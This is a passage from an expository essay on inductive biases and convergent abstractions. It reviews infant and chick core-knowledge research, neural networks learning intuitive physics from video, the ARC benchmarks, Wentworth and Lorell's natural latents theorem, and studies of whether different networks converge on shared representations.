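| Social beings | They share attention and emotions, and form lasting relationships | Newborns attend equally to the gaze of a person, a monkey and a sheep |
| Forms | Things of one kind, especially plants, have typical shapes and uses | The least studied of the six |

These assumptions are abstract enough to apply to a grape as well as a car. Spelke attributes this to their age. A system that appeared in a distant common ancestor had to keep working in every habitat its descendants moved into, so selection would have removed assumptions that suited only one habitat. Researchers have found similar limits in different species and cultures, as she would predict. Monkeys track about four objects at once. The Munduruku, an Amazonian people with no words for exact numbers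 beyond three, compare large sets as accurately as educated adults in France.

A strong bias can also make an animal ignore useful information. Disoriented rats in a rectangular room search for food at the right distance and direction from the walls. Two opposite corners fit that description, and the rats do not use a single white wall that would show which is correct. Spelke and Linda Hermer expected toddlers to do better, but found that they ignored brightly coloured walls too. Adults use both the shape of the room and the coloured wall.

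Spelke and Kinzler claim only that the principles are true at the scales where people and animals perceive and act. At the smallest and largest scales, objects are neither cohesive nor continuous. They also warn that a readiness to divide people into "us" and "them" may have helped our ancestors find trustworthy partners but can now contribute to discrimination and war. Core knowledge is therefore at best a good bias for a learner of roughly animal size that moves among solid things, and is of little help with tasks such as predicting which borrowers will default.

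Learning does not seem to change the core systems. According to Spelke, they work automatically, whatever we explicitly believe, so a physicist tracks moving objects in the same way as an infant. The principles therefore act like a restriction within each system, but only as a preference in the mind as a whole, because explicit reasoning can overrule them.

### What infants expect behind a screen

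Infants cannot say what they expect, so researchers measure how long they look. An infant looks less at an event as it repeats, and longer again after a change it notices. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, the infant sees a possible event and an impossible one that are otherwise alike. If it looks longer at the impossible one, it probably expected the possible one. Spelke (1994) counts such an expectation as knowledge only if the infant systematically uses it to infer things it cannot perceive.

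Philip Kellman and Spelke published a classic experiment of this kind in 1983. Four-month-olds saw a straight rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. Once they lost interest, the researchers removed the block and showed them either one connected rod or two short rods with a gap between them. Infants who had seen a still rod looked equally long at both. Those who had seen the rod's two visible ends move back and forth together looked longer at the two short rods, so they had apparently taken the ends to be parts of one object. Adults would see a single rod in both cases, because the ends line up and look alike.

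In the 1990s, Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a child's shoe that came out one at a time from opposite sides of a screen. They removed the screen to reveal either both objects or just one. The infants were no more surprised by one object than by two, although other trials showed that they had noticed the difference between the duck and the shoe. But when objects appeared in turn from behind two screens with a visible gap between them, infants looked longer if there was only one object, because a single object would have had to cross the gap without being seen.

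Both experiments reveal an inductive bias in the strict sense, because the infants must choose between explanations that fit everything they have seen. A connected rod and two separate pieces both fit the view of the two ends. One object that keeps changing between a duck and a shoe also fits what the infants saw, and ten-month-olds did not find it less likely than two objects. Their bias relies much more on how things move than on what they look like.

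Spelke favours an explanation by the cognitive scientists Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, who compare the object system to the physics engine of a video game. A physics engine takes the positions, sizes and motions of objects and calculates where they will be a moment later. An infant could run such a simulation forwards to predict where a hidden ball will emerge, and could use Bayes' rule to work backwards from what it sees and infer properties it cannot see, such as an object's weight.

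### Chicks that have seen one object

Four-month-olds have had time to learn about objects, so these experiments cannot show that the knowledge is innate. Newly hatched chicks can provide better evidence. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that chicks can walk on their first day and need no parental care, so researchers can control everything the chicks see.

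According to Spelke, newly hatched chicks recognise partly hidden objects and represent the continued existence of objects that move out of view. Newborn infants can also perceive a partly hidden moving rod as complete, though only if it appears to move in rapid jumps. She also describes an experiment by Eleanor Gibson, who raised cats in the dark and then placed them on a platform with an apparent drop on one side, covered by strong glass. Over the first few days, as their sight improved, the cats began to avoid that side. They cannot have learned this from experience, because every step they had taken there had been safe.

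Some of what chicks can do comes from fast learning rather than inborn knowledge. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) describes an experiment in which chicks were moved in darkness from the incubator to a chamber where the only object they saw was animated on a screen and shown from a limited range of angles. They later had to tell it from another object. They were right 79% of the time when it appeared from a familiar angle and 69% of the time when the angle was new, compared with 50% for guessing. No chick hatches knowing what that object looks like, so chicks must inherit a way of learning about objects from very little experience.

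### Helpers, hinderers and other objections

The best-known finding about infants' social knowledge has not held up well. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a character that tried and failed to climb a hill. A "helper" then pushed it up, and a "hinderer" pushed it down. When the infants could reach for either character, all twelve six-month-olds and fourteen of sixteen ten-month-olds chose the helper.

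*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports a large replication by ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant study together. Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 infants and included 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, in the analysis. Only 49% chose the helper, about what guessing would produce. In a control condition, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 56% chose the one that pushed it up, which was also not reliably different from chance. The researchers conclude that the preference for helpers is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later or does not exist.

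This result counts less against Spelke's theory than it might seem. She had already doubted that reaching for the helper showed a social preference, since infants also reach for things that interest them, and the helper produced the more interesting outcome. In her view, infants do not combine their knowledge of agents with their knowledge of social beings until they are about ten months old. Hamlin's *Core morality?* (2023) argues instead that younger infants do understand social goals, and the replication is more of a problem for that position. It is also a warning about small samples, which much infant research depends on.

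The evidence for the social system is the weakest in other ways too. Spelke acknowledges that mouth movements, such as sticking out the tongue, are the only actions newborns have repeatedly been shown to imitate. The object system has much stronger support, from studies of looking and reaching, brain measurements, and research on several species.

Other critics accept most of the findings but not the theory. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that Spelke treats core knowledge as simply a product of evolution and does not explain how it develops in each individual. She does suggest that a fetus might learn from data that its own brain generates, much as some networks train on invented data before they see real data. Before their eyes open, fetal mice have patterns of brain activity that resemble what they would see while moving forwards, and similar activity might simulate the movements of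 solid objects. This is still speculative for objects, so the criticism stands for now.

Margolis and Laurence criticise Spelke from the opposite side, arguing in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate* (2024) that her work supports innate concepts but that six systems are too few to account for them. Even people who believe in innate knowledge disagree about how much of it there is, so the table above is provisional.

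### Learning physics from video

Infants might be born with knowledge that a learner could also acquire from data. Researchers can test this with neural networks, because they know exactly what a network started with. They can show a network pairs of possible and impossible videos and measure its "surprise", the error in its predictions. The network gets a pair right if its error is larger on the impossible video, so guessing scores 50%.

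Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, built some core knowledge into their network, PLATO. It received each video frame already divided into objects, with each object tracked from one frame to the next. It learned from computer-generated videos to predict how the objects would move. About 28 hours of video were enough for PLATO to show more surprise at impossible events, such as one solid object passing through another, than at possible ones. Similar networks without the division into objects did much worse. Susan Hespos, an infant researcher who was not involved, told Scientific American that learning from experience can achieve a lot but has limits.

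Three years later, *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) reported good results from a network with no built-in objects. The network, V-JEPA, learns by predicting abstract summaries of the hidden parts of ordinary videos, rather than their pixels, and learns to produce those summaries at the same time. It scored 98% on IntPhys, a test of object permanence, continuity and constancy of shape, and did at least as well as human volunteers on a private version of the test. On two other tests it scored 66% and 62%. A network that predicted pixels did little better than an untrained one.

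Garrido and colleagues conclude that a learner does not need core knowledge to acquire intuitive physics. But their network was close to chance on solidity and collisions. Infants understand both early, and PLATO had been tested on them only in part. Garrido and colleagues also reported each network's best result on each property after varying how much of the video they showed it before measuring surprise. A version trained on 128 hours of video still scored above 70% on each property in IntPhys, but it saw each hour about 2,000 times, the equivalent of thirty years of viewing.

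A harder test, IntPhys2, adds moving cameras, changing shadows and more natural obstacles. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) compared four networks on IntPhys2, including one they trained on video from head cameras worn by three young children.

| Learner | Training video | Score on IntPhys2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's headcams | 50% |
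| V-JEPA 2, a larger successor | 1.73 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | 472 hours from children's headcams | 53% |
| V-JEPA, as trained by Garrido and colleagues | 128 hours of tutorials | 54% |
| People | – | 96% |

The fourth network had scored above 70% on the easier test, so what it had learned did not carry over to more realistic scenes. Using 3,700 times as much video as the headcams recorded made no clear difference either. The measure may be part of the problem. Su and colleagues found that a network's surprise was very similar for the possible and impossible video in each pair, so small amounts of noise could determine the score. They suggest that learners may also need information about their own movements and actions.

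Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, got much more out of headcam video by changing the learning task. Their network sees one frame and a random tenth of another from less than half a second later, and has to predict the rest of the later frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the network has to use the few visible patches of the second to work out how things moved. They trained it on 868 hours of video from 34 children.

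The researchers find an object in a picture by shifting one small patch and having the network predict the rest of the frame. Whatever moves with the patch belongs to the same object. This procedure almost states Spelke's principle of cohesion. The researchers supplied it, but the network had learned from video which parts of a scene move together. It found objects about as well as some systems trained on large sets of pictures in which people had outlined the objects. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

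On the researchers' own physics test, in which a hand pushes, lifts or separates objects, the network's predictions were right nearly every time in most categories, while those of V-JEPA trained on the same headcam video were not. The standard was low, since a prediction only had to be closer to the real outcome than a picture in which nothing had changed. The test also left out object permanence, the ability for which the evidence from infants and chicks is strongest, because a network given two frames cannot track something hidden for longer.

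*Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* reports that convolutional networks trained on chick's-eye images from a virtual copy of the chicks' chamber could recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks did. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) found the same for transformers, which have less built-in knowledge of images. The chicks showed recognition by walking up to the object they knew, but the researchers had to train an extra classifier on labelled examples to test the networks.

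These experiments can show that a kind of knowledge is learnable, but not that infants learn it. The headcam recordings come from children at least five months old, and infants already pass the moving-rod test by that age. The amounts of video are realistic, since Aw and colleagues equate 868 hours with about three months of waking life. A four-month-old could therefore have learned a good deal from experience, but a newborn or a newly hatched chick could not.

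Aw and colleagues also distinguish innate content, such as the concept of an object, from innate learning machinery, such as the task of predicting the next frame. PLATO had some innate content. The other networks had only learning machinery, but its design mattered a great deal. When trained on the same headcam video, Aw and colleagues' network learned physics that V-JEPA did not. A network without a built-in concept of objects can therefore still depend on a well-chosen bias.

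### Puzzles that assume only core knowledge

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet proposed testing learners on puzzles that require only core knowledge. He argued that a high score on an ordinary test may reflect what a system already knows instead of how well it learns. If all test-takers start with the same knowledge, differences in their scores should reflect how efficiently they learn.

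Each task in his test, ARC, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. For example, every shape might slide down until it touches another, or the second grid might contain only the shape that occurs most often in the first. The solver needs to recognise objects, contact, small numbers, simple geometry and sometimes goals, but doesn't need language or facts about the world.

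A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in 2025. The best AI score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, the best AI score was 0.50% at release, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September 2026.

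The high scores show that systems without hand-coded core knowledge can now solve most problems designed to require it, but they do not show how the systems learned to do so. Language models train on large amounts of text and code, and may also train on published ARC puzzles and many similar ones that developers generate. This could teach them the regularities that puzzle designers favour, which need not be the ones that infants rely on. Chollet designed ARC to equalise prior knowledge, which no one can do for a system trained on much of the internet.

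Low scores are equally hard to interpret. The 62.7% score came from the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The model had the same knowledge of objects and goals in both cases, so missing priors cannot explain the 37-point gap. The 0.50% score in March may likewise have reflected poor memory or planning as much as a lack of core knowledge.

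### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives the best-known argument against building such knowledge into machines. Sutton says the history of AI favours general methods that improve with more computing power. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built in what they knew about the subject. This helped at first, but progress slowed, and methods based on large-scale search and learning overtook theirs. Sutton specifically advises against building in ideas about space, objects and multiple agents, because he considers their complexity endless. He says designers should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity.

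This is advice to engineers, so it does not contradict Spelke's claims about infants. Computing power keeps getting cheaper for engineers, but a chick has to cope with the world on its first day. It has no time to learn from anything like V-JEPA 2's training video, which would take almost 200 years to watch. The genomic bottleneck is another reason to expect animals to inherit a few general principles like cohesion.

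The case for building in core knowledge is that it saves data, but how much it saves depends on the learner's computing power. Suppose a program that tracks objects behind screens is 10,000 bits long and predicts each frame of a video one bit better than any program that can't track hidden objects. Solomonoff's mixture starts with no special preference for the tracking program, but its total loss can exceed that program's by at most 10,000 bits. After 10,000 frames, the mixture has therefore done at least as well in total as every program that can't track hidden objects. Innate knowledge of hidden objects would save a learner with unlimited computing power about six minutes of ordinary video.

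Real learners take much longer because they have to search for a good program. The 128 hours of video that V-JEPA was trained on 2,000 times probably contained far more information about objects than it extracted. Core knowledge may therefore be valuable mainly because it shortens the search. That fits Sutton's history, since a shortcut matters less as computing power grows. It also explains why an animal with a small brain and little time would benefit from one.

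Sutton accepts some built-in assumptions. He notes that modern vision networks still build in convolution and a few kinds of invariance, which are assumptions about images. Video experiments favour his position to the extent that networks with no built-in concept of objects have learned to find objects and predict the effects of simple pushes. But no network trained on headcam video has been shown to track hidden objects reliably, which chicks seem able to do almost from hatching.

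## Whether shared structure leads learners to the same abstractions

If our world favours some biases over others, very different learners might form the same abstractions, dividing the world into the same objects, kinds and quantities. An abstraction summarises one part of a system, keeping what helps predict the other parts and dropping the rest. For example, the air temperature in one corner of a room is a good predictor of the temperature in the opposite corner, and the exact positions of the molecules add almost nothing.

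The argument that learners will share abstractions has four steps:

1. Tasks in our world share structure.
2. Some inductive biases exploit that structure.
3. Natural selection or training finds those biases.
4. Learners with good biases form the same abstractions.

The evidence for shared structure is good but uneven, since photographs and text have regularities that tabular data often lacks. Some inductive biases help in several fields. Selection and training can find them if they start with better assumptions than that every possibility is equally likely, though the biases they find may suit only one niche or one family of tasks.

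Learners might form different abstractions even if all of this were certain. A bias is good if it leads to good predictions, and learners can reach the same predictions in different ways.

### Equal predictions from different abstractions

Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions with radically different internal structures. For example, one learner might forecast the tides in a harbour from the positions of the moon and sun, while another adds up regular waves fitted to old records. Their forecasts could match for years, although nothing in the second learner represents the moon. Quine discussed this problem in 1975, and *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from it.

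Learners' abstractions also differ because of their goals, senses and computing limits. A creature that only needs drinking water does not need to distinguish drought from flood. A learner that explores only by touch can learn a ball's shape but not its colour. To predict traffic jams, a learner with little memory might track the average speed on each road, while one with more memory might track every car.

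### Natural latents

The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that many learners will converge on similar abstractions. According to his *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, people usually abstract by summarising the information in one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts, and these summaries can be very short compared with a full description. He proposes that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds arrive at approximately the same ones.

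The theorem that he and David Lorell proved is about latent variables, which are quantities that a learner's model uses to explain its observations but that the learner does not observe directly. It applies to two learners that make the same predictions about two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, neither part gives any further information about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
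- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Suppose one learner has a natural latent Λ, and the other has any latent M that meets the mediation condition for the same two parts. Then, by the theorem, Λ is a function of M.

The proof is short when both conditions hold exactly. Given M, the two parts are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both always equal Λ. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Λ has a single value for each value of M.

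If both learners have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the two carry the same information. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent is guaranteed to be a function of every possible M. The other learner could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as its latent, because either part trivially meets the mediation condition. A latent that is a function of every possible M must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

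The main physical example is a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives almost the same estimate of its temperature. Once the temperature is known, one can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one chunk from those in a distant chunk.

### Two halves of 1,000 tosses

Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads, its bias, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, and the two parts are the first 500 tosses and the last 500. The bias meets the mediation condition exactly, because someone who knows the bias is 60% learns nothing about the second half from seeing the first. It meets the redundancy condition approximately, because either half alone gives a close estimate of the bias. If the bias is 60%, the share of heads in either half will usually be within about four percentage points of that.

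Suppose another learner stores the first 500 tosses in order, without representing the bias. Its predictions for the second half can be just as good. We can estimate the bias from its record to within a few percentage points, as the theorem predicts. But we cannot work out the order of the tosses from the bias, so this learner's latent is not a function of the first learner's. The theorem shows only that the bias can be extracted from the record, so the second learner may never extract it.

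In the approximate version of the theorem, the uncertainty that remains about Λ once M is known is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy, all in bits. Wentworth and Lorell calculate these errors for two batches of 1,000 coin tosses, where M is the coin's bias and Λ is a cruder quantity, the side that came up more often in the first batch. The error in redundancy is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains once the second batch is known, which is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The error in mediation is zero, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Λ. For two batches of 500, the same calculation gives about 0.08 and 0.16 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair.

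The more common side is not a natural latent, because it fails the mediation condition. Heads is the more common side in a first half with 260 heads and in one with 450, but the two lead to very different predictions about the second half. The exact bias is not ideal either, because no finite number of tosses can reveal all its digits. A rounded bias is easier to recover from each half, but it leaves some of the correlation between the halves unexplained.

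The theorem's guarantee also depends on the choice of parts. If each part is a single toss, the coin's bias still meets the mediation condition, but one toss gives very little information about the bias, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

### What the theorem leaves open

Not every system has a natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from each part separately and the parts are independent once its value is known. A natural latent also isn't always a short summary, since for two copies of a book it is the entire text.

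In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan reviewed Wentworth's programme, before the theorem appeared in its present form. They objected that several of the programme's key claims had no theoretical support and that its results did not cover how a mind encodes an abstraction. Wentworth largely agreed that this support was missing. He had assumed, from his intuitions about physics, that whatever links distant parts of a system would have few dimensions, and he conceded that this is arguably untrue in general.

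The newer theorem makes part of the programme precise, but it assumes much of the agreement it might have explained, because both learners must already divide the world into the same parts and make the same predictions about them. A learner that expects emeralds to turn blue tomorrow makes different predictions from ours, so the theorem does not apply to it. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition, which they do not prove, for why learners might use natural latents and not merely have the information to compute them. A natural latent is the smallest summary that meets the mediation condition, which would suit a learner that can pass on only a little information. It is also the largest summary that every part reveals, which would suit a learner that must cope with losing some of its inputs.

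### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Researchers can look for convergence directly in neural networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claimed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different training data and goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In their analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same events.

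A network represents each input as a long list of numbers. The lists from two networks are not directly comparable, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network places close together. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbours in each network and counted how many the two networks shared. If they share three of the ten nearest, the picture scores 0.3.

Huh and colleagues first applied this to 78 vision networks. Networks that did well on a wide range of tasks had similar neighbours, while weaker ones varied more. The researchers then gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language models, and compared the neighbours. Better language models matched the vision networks more closely, with scores up to 0.16. Random neighbours would score about 0.01 and identical ones 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is a strong match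 with some noise or a poor match with major differences left to explain.

They propose three causes of convergence:

- Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less choice.
- Larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to have the best representation within reach.
- Networks prefer simple functions, and this preference narrows the choice among those that fit the data.

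These causes are plausible, but none guarantees that learners end up with the same abstractions. Several solutions can fit even a large set of tasks, and the argument about size depends on the assumption that there is one best representation. A shared preference for simplicity leads networks to the same function only if they also share a measure of simplicity, and changing the activation function can change that measure.

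Huh and colleagues can prove convergence in an idealised world made of separate events. They consider networks that learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the similarity between a and b in the best such network is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. If red and orange each appear in 10% of scenes and both appear in 4%, they occur together four times as often as chance predicts, which is 2 bits. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, these frequencies are the same for pictures and for words, so both networks learn the same similarities. In a small test on real data, similarities between colours learned from pictures and from text roughly matched each other, and also matched how people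 perceive colours.

Real pictures and captions do not correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also accept that networks built for a narrow purpose may not converge, and that researchers may be steering AI towards human-like representations.

Philosophers have questioned both the name and the evidence. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks are similar but rejects the Platonic explanation, arguing that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so nothing can converge on it. This is a fair objection to the slogan, but the formula above does describe a representation that networks could converge on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity scores cannot settle what a representation is about. Suppose the same internal activity occurs in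 response to dogs and to foxes at dusk. It might represent "dog" and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "dog or fox at dusk" and always be right. Two networks that share this activity would get the same similarity score in either case.

### Recalibrated scores

Larger networks can have higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to the world. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two. Some measures give higher scores by chance when networks describe each input with more numbers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could match well by chance. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600.

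To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, repeat the whole search for the best match, and do this many times. The level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed becomes the new zero:

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold).

With a threshold of 0.2, for example, an observed score of 0.3 becomes 0.125. Anything below the threshold counts as zero.

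The researchers applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. It reduced the correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85, but the networks did not agree on how far away those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other.

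In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply that this comparison changes two things at once, because the neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the overall measures are global and depend on them. They built a global measure that ignores distances. For each representation, it joins all the inputs into one network with the smallest possible total link length, then counts the links that two representations share. This measure also rose with ability after the correction. The trend weakened both locally and globally as they required the lengths of the shared links to match more closely.

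The new global measure partly repeats the local one, because the shortest set of links always includes the link between each input and its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of the set. The finding about distances does not depend on this, and Gröger and colleagues found the same.

### Ten neighbours among 15 million

In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the collection, and many are not very similar to it. Two networks may therefore share a neighbour only because the collection contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with much larger collections. For one vision network and one language model, the share of the ten nearest neighbours that matched fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pictures to 0.008 among 15 million. The lower score is still far above chance, but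 pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored much higher, between 0.35 and 0.62, in the larger collections.

A vision network and a language model can find different but equally sensible neighbours for the same thing. Given a photograph of a car, the vision network may find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car in any pose.

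When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1% of each collection, the agreement did not fall as the collection grew. Vision and language networks therefore share broad categories but arrange the members of a category differently. Lengthening the captions stopped helping somewhere between 100 and 250 words, so missing detail in the text does not fully explain the gap. Recent language models also no longer became more similar to vision networks as their scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge improved.

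These results are stronger evidence against a single shared representation than against shared abstractions. An abstraction drops detail, so learners could agree that something is a car and still differ about which other cars are most like it. But a common human source is also most likely to matter for broad categories, because people wrote the captions and chose words for the kinds of things they themselves distinguish.

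### Molecules and brains

Molecules are a better test in this respect because their behaviour does not depend on how people describe them. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as input in the form of a string of symbols, and others take the positions of its atoms in space. The models' representations were more similar to one another than those of vision and language networks are, and models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately had representations closer to those of the best model.

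For the small molecules in this comparison, however, the string contains most of the relevant information about the shape, so the two kinds of model received nearly the same information. When Edamadaka and colleagues arranged the models in a family tree by similarity, training data influenced the grouping more than architecture did. On structures very unlike those in their training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. Models can therefore have similar representations because they fail in the same way, as well as because they have learned the same things about the world.

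Brains differ from artificial networks in what they are made of and how they came about. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one vision network from scratch, varying its size, the length of training and the type of image. They then used weighted sums of the network's activity to predict the brain activity of people looking at photographs. For the largest network, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity in brain scans rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after. The untrained network's score suggests that part of the similarity comes from the design alone.

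The type of image also mattered. Raugel and colleagues trained three otherwise identical networks on ten million images each, using everyday photographs, satellite pictures or microscope pictures of cells. All three became more similar to the brain during training, so even images our ancestors never saw can teach a network some of the features that brains use. The network trained on everyday photographs became the most similar. This is good evidence that experience shapes the result, but every network had the same type of architecture and training goal. The score also shows only that one can calculate some brain activity from the network, not that the network and the brain use the same abstractions.

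### Texture and shape

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that people and networks can use different abstractions for the same task. They made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When people chose one of the two animals, they went by shape about 96% of the time. A standard network trained on the ImageNet photographs went by shape 22% of the time.

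A network can classify ordinary photographs by either shape or texture, because things shaped like cats nearly always have fur. Geirhos and colleagues kept the architecture and labels the same but trained a network on copies of the photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. This network relied on shape 81% of the time, so the training pictures had changed the abstraction it learned.

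A much larger network, which Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues trained on billions of pictures in 2023, went by shape 87% of the time without such repainting. This fits the prediction that larger networks become more like people, though the network also differed from the earlier one in architecture and training data. Similarity scores can miss differences in which clues learners use. On ordinary photographs, a learner that relies on fur and one that relies on outlines may share many neighbours, and the difference between them shows only on unusual pictures in which the two clues conflict.

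### An experiment to separate the causes

Most of the networks in these comparisons learn from overlapping collections of internet data. Many are transformers, and many learn by predicting missing parts of their input. Researchers also keep and copy the designs that work. Any of these factors could make networks similar even if the world did not favour one set of abstractions.

An experiment could separate these causes by using invented worlds. In one world, a hidden quantity like temperature would meet both of Wentworth and Lorell's conditions. A control world would have the same correlations between pairs of neighbouring points, but no such quantity. Researchers would train several kinds of learner in each world, such as transformers, convolutional networks, decision trees and programs evolved by random mutation. The learners would have different sensors and goals, and no two would train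 on the same examples. Researchers would compare only learners that predict about equally well, to avoid mistaking a difference in skill for a difference in abstraction.

The researchers would then check whether they could infer the hidden quantity from each learner's internal state. They would also change the part of the state they inferred it from and see whether the predictions changed as they would if the quantity itself had changed. The second check is necessary because a learner can contain the information without using it, as the learner that memorised 500 tosses did.

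If the world causes the convergence, learners of every kind should use the quantity in the first world, and learners of different kinds should share much less in the control world. If common design causes it, transformers should resemble each other in both worlds and differ from the evolved programs even in the first world. If shared examples cause it, the similarity should fall when each learner gets its own sample of the same world. Both the world and the design could contribute, and the comparison would show how much each does.

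Results from invented worlds apply only to worlds like them. To test our own, researchers could use recordings not made for people to look at or read, such as earthquake measurements or deep-ocean sound. Raugel and colleagues made a start with satellite and microscope images, but did not vary the kind of learner or its goal.
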